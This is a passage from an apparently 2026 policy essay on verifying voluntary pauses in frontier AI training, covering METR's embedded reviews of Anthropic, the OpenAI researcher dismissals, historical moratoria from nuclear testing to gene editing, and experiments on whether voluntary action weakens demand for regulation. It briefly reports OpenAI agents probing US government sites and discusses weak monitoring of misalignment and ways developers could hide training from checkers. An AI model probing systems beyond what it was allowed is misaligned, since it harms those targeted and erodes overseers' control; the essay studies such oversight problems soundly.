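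An embedded team with access to the right records could learn quite a lot about a halt. It could see what the main clusters were running, check whether a new model had begun to appear in internal tools, and ask engineers what they were working on. It could compare recorded jobs with the number of chips to look for unexplained use. It could also question a suspicious label, since its members would understand the work and be able to read the code.

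However, it couldn't rule out work on computers that the company had not disclosed, or work by a partner for the company. Six people also can't follow everything at a company with thousands of employees. Most importantly, they can confirm a halt only if someone has given them that job. METR's published work at Anthropic has been about risk, not about whether development has halted.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, show how much an outside review depends on access. Their October review for METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, under an arrangement that predated the employee-like access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the models' limited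 abilities rather than its safeguards. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and some examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and no conclusion changed during its checks. This is a fairly good sign that the company will let critics publish. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can test its reasoning and notice gaps, but they have little chance of finding something the company left out. Checking a pause in the same way would mean reading a company's statement that it had stopped.

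By November, METR had much more access but was less free to publish what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

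The access produced new information, which was less reassuring than the public report. In that report, published in August, Anthropic said AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

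Confirming a halt should require disclosing fewer secrets than assessing a model's risks. An evaluator could publish "no training job above this size ran between these dates" without helping a competitor much. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but companies would have a far weaker excuse for redacting important evidence.

Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

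These ties could easily affect a difficult judgement about whether a model is dangerous. They matter less for checking whether a cluster was running a training job on a particular day. For a pause, the evaluators' lack of authority is the more serious objection. A bank can't dismiss a supervisor whose powers come from the law, whereas Anthropic decides how long METR stays and what it can see. A company that planned to cheat could withdraw access first, which would itself be a warning if the evaluators were free to announce it immediately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings hardly affect a company's decisions.

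### Whether insiders will speak

Employees are the most likely to know if a halt is not genuine. They can see when work has been relabelled, which satellites and power meters could not detect, and many already know researchers outside the company. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. But employees speak only if they think it is safe.

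A dispute at OpenAI in October bears directly on this. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled anything. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

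Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to study the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

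Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or which rule they broke. Companies do need to protect their secrets, even from well-meaning staff, and the case is not evidence that OpenAI was hiding any training. But whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators, because an employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an approved evaluator, and doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, has good reason to say less.

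The first report of the dismissals appeared on the day OpenAI quietly resumed its halted training, three weeks before the company announced the restart. During those weeks, employees were among the few people who could have told the public about it. There is no sign that any of them wanted to, but the news of the dismissals would have made it an unusually bad time to try.

A company could reduce this problem by stating in advance that staff may tell a named evaluator anything about whether it is keeping a pause. This permission would be much narrower than a general right to disclose, so it would put few commercial secrets at risk. A law against retaliation would make the permission harder to withdraw.

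### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Governments have concealed large treaty violations for much longer than any AI pause has lasted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty took effect in 1975 and bans developing or possessing biological weapons, but it has no routine inspections. At about the same time, Soviet leaders expanded their weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, later said that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

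In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which several respected Western scientists found plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Scientists who then visited Sverdlovsk found that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant on a single day.

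Foreign governments therefore had strong grounds for suspicion four years after the treaty took effect, a senior witness after 14 years and an admission after 17. If there had been a 5% chance of a decisive disclosure each month, the programme would have had about a 1 in 5,500 chance of lasting 14 years without one. The true monthly chance was evidently far lower, though famous deceptions are a biased sample because those that fail quickly seldom become famous.

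Biopreparat could use its civilian work to explain its buildings, staff and equipment, much as an AI developer could use customer service or safety research to explain a busy computing cluster. The treaty, like the halts of 2026, relied on trust. Alibek wrote that he had believed the United States was running its own secret programme until he visited American sites in 1991 and found none. Without verification, people on one side can persuade themselves that the other is cheating and feel justified in doing the same.

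The dictatorship that ran the biological programme could isolate its scientists, restrict their travel and threaten them with prison, whereas American AI researchers change employers often and argue with their companies in public. The programme also needed no component as scarce or easy to count as an advanced chip. It is a reasonable warning that a state could run a secret project during a long agreement, but it is poor evidence of how long a company in California could hide a training run.

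### Soviet whaling

Whaling is a useful precedent for a pause that relies on AI companies to report on themselves. From 1948 until the early 1970s, Soviet fleets systematically falsified the catches they reported to the International Whaling Commission, which set limits for its members. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham later estimated that the fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left roughly 180,000 of them out of the official figures. In the southern hemisphere, they killed more than 48,000 humpback whales and reported fewer than 3,000.

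The Soviet government appointed the inspectors on its factory ships. Foreign scientists saw humpback numbers off Australia and New Zealand collapse in the early 1960s and couldn't explain it from the reported catches. The Commission's members discussed international observers for years before placing them on ships in 1972. The large-scale falsification mostly ended after that, but it stayed secret until 1993, when Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to Yeltsin, made it public. Biologists who had worked with the fleets had kept many of the true records, which made it possible to reconstruct the catch.

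The Soviet state owned the fleets, so no private company was deceiving its government. Scientists can also find evidence of whaling by counting the surviving whales, but AI training leaves no such evidence. The closest equivalent would be a company that had a much better model after a pause than its declared work could explain, and that evidence would appear only once the pause was over.

The reporting arrangements are a closer match. A company that logs its own computing, sorts the jobs by its own definitions and appoints its own checkers is much like a whaling fleet inspected by its own government. The whalers' false figures were detailed and regular, and scientists used them for more than two decades to help set catch limits. A fortnightly table of chip-hours could mislead regulators in the same way unless someone independent can compare it with what the chips did.

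## What earlier voluntary moratoria achieved

The whaling limits and the ban on biological weapons were legal obligations, which the Soviet government secretly broke. The AI halts of 2026 depended only on the companies' promises, so they are more like voluntary moratoria, in which governments or scientists pause without being legally required to. Five such cases from nuclear weapons and biology have good records of who stopped, who continued and what happened afterwards.

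### The nuclear testing halt of 1958 to 1961

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Radioactive fallout from these tests alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally stopping its tests, which put Washington under great pressure to do the same.

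That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to check a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did too. Talks on a permanent ban were to open on October 31. All three countries hurried through last tests in September and October.

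Nobody built the 170 monitoring posts, so each side could check the other's compliance only with its own instruments and spies. The promises also grew vaguer. Eisenhower's one-year pledge expired, and in January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless the West did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. France had promised nothing and exploded its first bomb that February, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

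During its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, the United States continued experiments that came close to breaking its promise. Thorn and Westervelt's *Hydronuclear Experiments* describes how the Los Alamos weapons laboratory brought nuclear material to the brink of a chain reaction, and sometimes very slightly past it. Some of the experiments released an insignificant amount of fission energy. They revealed safety faults in several weapons, but engineers could not make some of the necessary design changes until full testing resumed, so the halt delayed some safety work as well as the arms race.

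On August 31, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing, and it did so the next day. It carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. President Kennedy put the largest at 58 megatons, though later estimates are nearer 50. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the following spring.

The two countries set off more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. At the average pace of 1953 to 1958, the three powers would have conducted about 110 atmospheric tests during the 34 months of the halt and about 50 in the 16 months after it, so the later surge more than made up for the missed tests. Testing was already speeding up in 1958, so this comparison exaggerates the rebound, and the number of tests is only a rough guide to how fast weapons improved. Even so, this looks more like catch-up than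 what happened with most of the technologies Heninger examined.

### Cover for preparation, or groundwork for a treaty?

Kennedy thought the Soviet Union had exploited the halt in nuclear testing. In his broadcast address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), he said it had secretly prepared its tests for many months while its diplomats negotiated. He vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that staying ready to test in case the other side cheated was no solution, because a free society cannot keep its best scientists working on an experiment that may never happen.

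Intelligence estimates partly support him. According to briefing minutes in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, CIA official Herbert Scoville thought that the Soviet Union had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring of 1961, and that its design work had continued vigorously since 1958.

These dates also weaken the charge that the halt was a trap from the start. If the logistics began in spring 1961, the Soviet Union had by then observed the halt for well over two years. Its design work did not break its promise, which covered only explosions. Kennedy was justifying his own return to atmospheric testing, and he conceded that the Soviet series had not by itself given Moscow nuclear superiority.

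In the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev tells India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the Soviet tests were a necessary response to Western threats. In May 1961 his government had threatened to resume testing if France continued its own tests, but the American negotiator Charles Stelle pointed out that France had not tested since that threat. Soviet generals had been pressing Khrushchev to resume, as the Pentagon had pressed Eisenhower and Kennedy.

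The halt in testing can also be read as preparation for the 1963 test ban treaty. The negotiations that began with it came fairly close to success. By spring 1960 the two sides had agreed on the outline of a ban on all but small underground tests, which they would suspend voluntarily. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1, ending the chance of a quick agreement.

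Inspections remained the obstacle. American officials at first wanted 20 a year and later thought 8 to 10 would be enough. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. In 1963 the two sides avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. The United States had first suggested such a ban in 1959, during the halt.

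The halt probably helped to start the negotiations but did little to finish them. The final agreement came almost two years after the halt collapsed, following the Cuban missile crisis, secret letters between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) held back underground tests while talks were under way but refused to accept another "indefinite moratorium". In the June speech he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He objected to open-ended halts without inspection but was still willing to use short or conditional ones to help negotiations.

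The Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China went on testing in the atmosphere. It did much less to restrain the arms race, because underground tests became routine. Burr and Montford judge that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop new weapons.

### The testing moratoria since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That year the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it. But *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) explains that the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have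 not. The major powers have relied on voluntary moratoria for three decades. Since 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are definitely known to have tested nuclear weapons.

One reason for this success is that a large breach would be obvious. The treaty's monitoring network, which already operates, has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests. Another reason is that the leading powers lose little by stopping. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 1,030 American, 715 Soviet and 45 Chinese tests. In *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Rusten (2026) notes that American officials have certified every year since 1996 that testing is unnecessary, because they can rely on computer simulations and experiments without nuclear explosions. She thinks China would gain most from a return to testing but is very unlikely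 to go first.

In Downs and colleagues' terms, this cooperation is fairly shallow for the two countries with the most data. It is therefore weak evidence that rivals would observe an equally long halt in AI, where they would give up far more by stopping.

The nuclear testing moratoria are now under more strain than at any time since they began. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and Putin ordered his military to prepare options for testing. Trump's energy secretary said within days that no nuclear explosions were planned, but Rusten considers the matter unsettled.

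In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, in a large underground chamber to muffle the blast. China denied it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but they were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which it can identify a nuclear explosion. On-site inspections might have settled the question, but the treaty allows them only once it enters into force, which has not happened.

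By October nobody had independently confirmed the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that Washington was pressing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. A suspected breach that nobody can check may harm a voluntary halt nearly as much as a real one, because it gives the accuser the same excuse to leave.

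### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally give common bacteria dangerous new properties. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of the work, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

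The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. The claim is still quite believable, because few groups had mastered the technique, they mostly knew each other, and a scientist gained little from an experiment he could not publish. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the method, were among the letter's 11 signatories.

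About 150 scientists from several countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to its risk, which ended the moratorium after seven months. In 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines, which researchers it funded had to follow.

Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The timing was fortunate, because a few years later a moratorium would have required companies to give up revenue as well as scientists to wait. Later experience suggested that the dangers were much smaller than the signatories had feared. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause their work and write rules, but not that their pause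 prevented a disaster.

### The pause in virus research funding, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research alters viruses or other germs to give them new abilities, such as the ability to spread more easily. In 2012 two groups revealed they had made a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. Scientists responded with a voluntary moratorium of about a year, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In 2014 a series of safety lapses at government laboratories prompted the US government to pause funding for certain types of this research, according to the NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014).

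From October 17, 2014, federal agencies withheld money for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could legally continue, but the pause constrained researchers who depended on federal grants because the government could refuse to fund their experiments.

Officials still had to decide which experiments the pause covered. The health department, HHS, said the NIH had first identified 18 projects that might be affected and had asked the scientists in charge to assess whether the pause applied to them. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that Francis Collins, the head of the NIH, later put the number of affected projects at 21, of which 10 received exemptions and could eventually go ahead. Some exemptions may well have been justified,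 since work on vaccines and surveillance can require altered viruses, but someone who knew only that the government had paused this research would have overestimated how much had stopped.

The government had said from the start that it would use the pause to write a new policy, which took over three years. On December 19, 2017, HHS published a framework known as P3CO, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) describes the framework as a condition for lifting the pause. Under the framework, independent experts had to evaluate the safety, benefits and ethics of a proposal to create or use an especially dangerous enhanced pathogen before HHS could consider it.

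Under the new policy framework, which is no longer in force, the review group examined only four projects, according to *Research Reviews* from ASPR, the HHS office that handled the cases. Two of these dated from 2013, before the pause. Perhaps very few scientists proposed such dangerous work, or perhaps funding agencies interpreted the definition so narrowly that they referred almost nothing. Inconsistent terminology did not help. The Congressional Research Service (2022) found that people used three different terms for this research interchangeably.

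### Heritable genome editing, 2015 to 2018

Changes to the DNA of a human embryo can pass to all later generations. In December 2015, after the new technique CRISPR had made such changes much easier, the American, British and Chinese academies of science held a summit in Washington. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research, including on early embryos, but called any clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was broad agreement in society.

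Nobody had formally accepted this call for restraint. Many clinics and laboratories around the world had the skills to do the work it covered, and the organisers had no way to monitor them.

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. The summit's organising committee condemned the procedure as irresponsible, but also suggested that it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Campaigners wanted something stricter. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) described the 2015 text as "intended to reassure civil society that the scientific community could regulate itself". The Center's own article, *The Scandal and the Summit*, called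 for an enforceable global agreement.

A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Both penalties came too late to prevent the children's embryos from being edited. Nobody else is known to have done the same, so the call for restraint seems to have held elsewhere, though many countries already had laws against it. One violator among thousands of capable scientists is a good record for an appeal without enforcement. It may not be good enough for AI, because one violator with a sufficiently dangerous model could do far more harm than He did.

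### The moratoria compared

| Halt | Who stopped | Who did not | What anyone checked | How it ended | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | France; weapons design everywhere | Each side watched the other from outside | The Soviet Union resumed during the Berlin crisis | 1963 treaty, without underground tests |
| Nuclear tests since the 1990s | All five major nuclear powers | India and Pakistan until 1998; North Korea until 2017 | A global network detects all but very small explosions | Still in place, under strain | 1996 treaty, not in force |
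| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Apparently everyone able to do the work | Nobody known; other experiments continued | Nothing, formally | Asilomar conference, after seven months | NIH guidelines of 1976 |
| Virus research, 2014–17 | Federally funded projects within the definition | 10 exempted projects; other funders | Officials discussed each project with its scientists | The government lifted it once a new policy was ready | P3CO reviews, four in all |
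| Genome editing, from 2015 | Nearly all scientists | He Jiankui | Nothing | One breach, revealed after the births | Criminal law in China; no global agreement |

This table cannot support a reliable success rate, partly because the successes are hard to count. New rules followed the 1958 halt, but only after it had collapsed. The 1996 treaty is still not in force. The virus policy took more than three years to write and then led to only four reviews. China's law was a response to a breach. Depending on the scoring, anywhere from one to all five of the halts led to rules. Even four successes in five randomly chosen cases would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. These cases were chosen because they are famous, not at random, and many other halts may have failed without anyone recording them.

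The cases are more useful for showing how particular conditions help. The evidence is strongest for visibility, because the 1963 nuclear test ban negotiations allow a comparison within a single case. The same governments agreed to ban the tests they could detect from outside but failed to agree on underground tests, which they could not reliably detect. AI training resembles underground tests in this respect.

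Voluntary moratoria are also easier to keep when participants lose little by stopping. The biologists of 1974 gave up a few months of work, and the United States and Russia can maintain their nuclear weapons without test explosions. In 1961, by contrast, both superpowers had new weapons they badly wanted to test. OpenAI and Anthropic are under commercial pressure that the biologists hardly felt.

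Having few participants makes a moratorium easier to agree on, but the 1958 halt collapsed even with only three. It may also make each defection more damaging, since the others are more likely to follow. The large number of scientists able to edit embryos had the opposite effect. Persuading almost all of them did not prevent one man's breach, but the rest did not follow him.

The two halts that ended in an orderly way both had a plan from the start for what would replace them. Berg and colleagues asked for a meeting and guidelines in the same letter that proposed the moratorium, and the US government paused virus funding explicitly to write a policy. The 2023 AI letter also included such a plan, but no company stopped. In 2026 companies did stop, but OpenAI's halts ended when the company was satisfied with its own repairs, and Anthropic's delay has a date for resuming training but no deadline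 for anyone to write a rule.

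## How pauses affect public and government demand for rules

Whether anyone writes rules during a pause depends partly on how much voters and officials want them. Voluntary restraint could weaken that demand by persuading people that companies are already handling the problem. The argument that pauses create false reassurance rests largely on this claim. Researchers have tested it in other fields, mostly environmental policy, with mixed results.

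### Experiments in which voluntary action weakened support

The experiments closest to an AI pause are about companies that restrain themselves. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, government officials and environmental activists (reached with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group). In all three groups, fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by firms reduced the demand for much tougher government regulation.

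Activists and officials reacted the same way as voters. This matters because most voters will never contact a legislator about AI, and a bill has little chance if the people who usually push for it lose interest.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This complicates efforts to improve on the halts of 2026. A voluntary pause by all the leading developers would reduce risk more than a halt at OpenAI alone, but it would probably also do more to persuade people that they don't need a law.

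In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra explained that firms may do more than the law requires to signal to citizens, activist groups and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves and that onerous rules are unnecessary. The signal can work whether or not the firm is sincere.

Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, found a similar effect when people thought about their own efforts. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes his survey of about 12,000 people in Japan, where the government had encouraged everyone to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Werfel asked all of them how much they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half also received a checklist of energy-saving actions and marked the ones they took, and this group was about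 13% less likely to support the tax. Kubota doesn't specify whether this was a relative fall or a fall of 13 percentage points. If 50% of the group without the checklist supported the tax, support in the checklist group would be 43.5% with a relative fall and 37% with a percentage-point fall.

Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned most sharply against government action. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect, which suggests that people need to feel they have done a reasonable amount before they decide the government need not do more. However, ticking a box to say that recycling was important lowered support by 15%, even though it involved no action. Werfel tested whether feeling morally good explained the result, but the test was inconclusive.

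David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested a choice closer to the one lawmakers face between a weak measure and a strong one. The weak measure was a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable energy unless they opted out, and the strong one was a carbon tax. Some participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, the researchers varied which measure people considered first. They also repeated the test with pensions, where the nudge was automatic enrolment in a savings plan and the strong measure was a larger Social Security tax.

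| Participants and policy | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge on offer or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people, carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, same design | 72% | 63% (not significant) |
| 399 people, tax described as more painful | 46% | 38% (not significant) |
| About 400 people, painful carbon tax | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 people, same tax with a pensions nudge | 44% | 44% |
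| 409 people, carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| 401 people, Social Security tax | 59% | 41% |
| 321 public policy graduates, carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| 320 public policy graduates, Social Security tax | 64% | 54% (not significant) |

Participants could support both the nudge and the tax, but many who would otherwise have supported the tax did not when the nudge was also available. The pensions nudge did not affect support for the carbon tax, so a reluctance to approve two policies at once does not explain the drop. People seem to have thought that the nudge to cut emissions dealt with the problem. Participants in the first experiment rated it about as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The public policy graduates, over half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy, rated the nudge slightly higher.

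The second and third rows repeat the first experiment. Support moved in the same direction, but neither result was statistically significant. Across all the researchers' environmental results combined, the average effect was 0.3 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). Social scientists usually call that small to moderate, but a shift of 10 to 15 points can decide whether a policy has a majority.

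New Zealand researchers found the same pattern in a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties, described by Landcare Research, a government-owned institute. Some owners first read about how important it was for individuals to save energy and reduce waste, and this lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture. According to the abstract of *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), this matters because national policy often has more potential to cut emissions than anything households do.

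### When the effect disappears or reverses

Other experiments have found little or no crowding-out. *Moderating spillover* reports that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support dropped only under particular conditions, one of which was that individuals rather than industry bore the policy's costs.

There is good reason to expect less crowding-out in AI than in climate policy. A carbon tax raises voters' own heating bills, which gives them a motive to believe that something cheaper will do. A few very large companies would pay most of the cost of a cap on training. But the motive could return if people came to see slower AI as a cost to themselves. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that global markets dipped in September after the leading companies endorsed a slowdown. Anyone with a pension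 has some stake in those markets.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found the opposite effect to Malhotra and colleagues. In two studies, companies' announcements that they were adopting practices such as sustainable forestry or selling only cage-free eggs could increase public support for a law requiring those practices, though the effect depended on people's politics. One possible reason is that an announcement makes people notice a problem they had not thought of as one for the law. A company that adopts a practice also shows that the practice is feasible, which makes it harder for its competitors to argue that a law would ruin them.

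The two results are compatible if a company's action both draws attention to a problem and appears to solve part of it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much people already knew about the problem. The attack on Hugging Face had been in the news for weeks by the time OpenAI announced its first halt, so people had less to learn about the danger from the halt.

In the last experiment by Hagmann and his colleagues, support for the carbon tax fell from 70% to 60% when people considered the nudge first, a drop just short of statistical significance. When people were told how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax was 72%. Support for the nudge hardly changed, at 82% without the information and 79% with it. People could therefore support a weak measure and still want a strong one, as long as they knew how little the weak one would do.

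AI companies could easily apply this. Anthropic, for example, could have announced its delay with an estimate of its effect, such as Lifland's two to three days. In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) recommends presenting a voluntary climate action as one step towards a larger goal. Similarly, a halt that a company describes as a stopgap until Congress acts should do less damage than one it describes as a solution. Both companies combined their halts with calls for government action, whereas firms typically adopt voluntary programmes to avoid regulation.

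None of these experiments concerned AI, and most measured opinions within minutes of a prompt. They show that crowding-out can happen and under what conditions, but not whether it lasts until a legislature votes.

### The dispute over human rights treaties

Governments can also use a promise to relieve pressure for real change. In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. She found that countries often broke the human rights treaties they had ratified. After she allowed for other differences between countries, ratification was fairly often associated with worse practices. She argued that when nobody monitors or enforces a treaty, a government earns praise for the commitment it expresses by ratifying, and may then face less pressure to change what it does.

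Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks disputed this the following year. They argued that her measures were unreliable because they depended on reported abuses. A government that joins a treaty may let in more observers, who then report more torture even if there is less of it. They also thought it was a mistake to look for an effect at the date of ratification, since a treaty works gradually as courts, officials and campaigners begin to use it. And they saw little evidence that ratification reduces the pressure on a government, since it may instead give critics a standard to cite against the government.

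Later work strengthened their first objection. The political scientist Christopher Fariss showed in 2014 that monitors had become stricter over the decades and now counted abuses they would once have missed or excused. After he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the torture convention tended to respect human rights more than countries that had not. Hathaway's statistical finding therefore only weakly supports the claim that unenforced promises make conduct worse. Her account of why a government might ratify insincerely remains plausible, especially where nobody can check whether it complies.

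Goodman and Jinks's point about measurement applies to AI. By late September 2026, OpenAI had shared six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and introduced a system for tracking and disclosing such cases (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). More reported incidents after a halt could mean that the models had become more dangerous, or only that the company was looking harder and hiding less. Judging the halts by incident counts would therefore penalise the company for reporting them.

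### How a halt can act as an alarm

A halt can also increase demand for rules. When a company gives up profitable work, outsiders have reason to think it has seen something dangerous. A halt is more convincing than a speech about risk because it costs the company more, so the most expensive halts should cause the most alarm.

Announcing a pause may both alarm and reassure people. Someone's demand for a law plausibly depends on how large they think the danger is and how much of it they expect companies to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter puts the danger at 20% and expects companies to remove a tenth of it, leaving 18%. After the announcement, the voter puts the danger at 30%. If the voter now trusts companies to remove half of it, 15% remains, and the voter's demand for a law falls despite the greater alarm. If the voter distrusts companies and expects them to remove only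 a fifth, 24% remains, and demand rises.

Polls that measure only worry about AI don't distinguish between these two voters. Distrust of AI companies usually makes cooperation harder, but it also protects the public against false reassurance.

### What pollsters found before and after the halts

Most Americans wanted slower AI development and more regulation well before any company stopped. In summer 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67% support for a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". That December, Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development over rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China, though they agreed much less about who should regulate AI.

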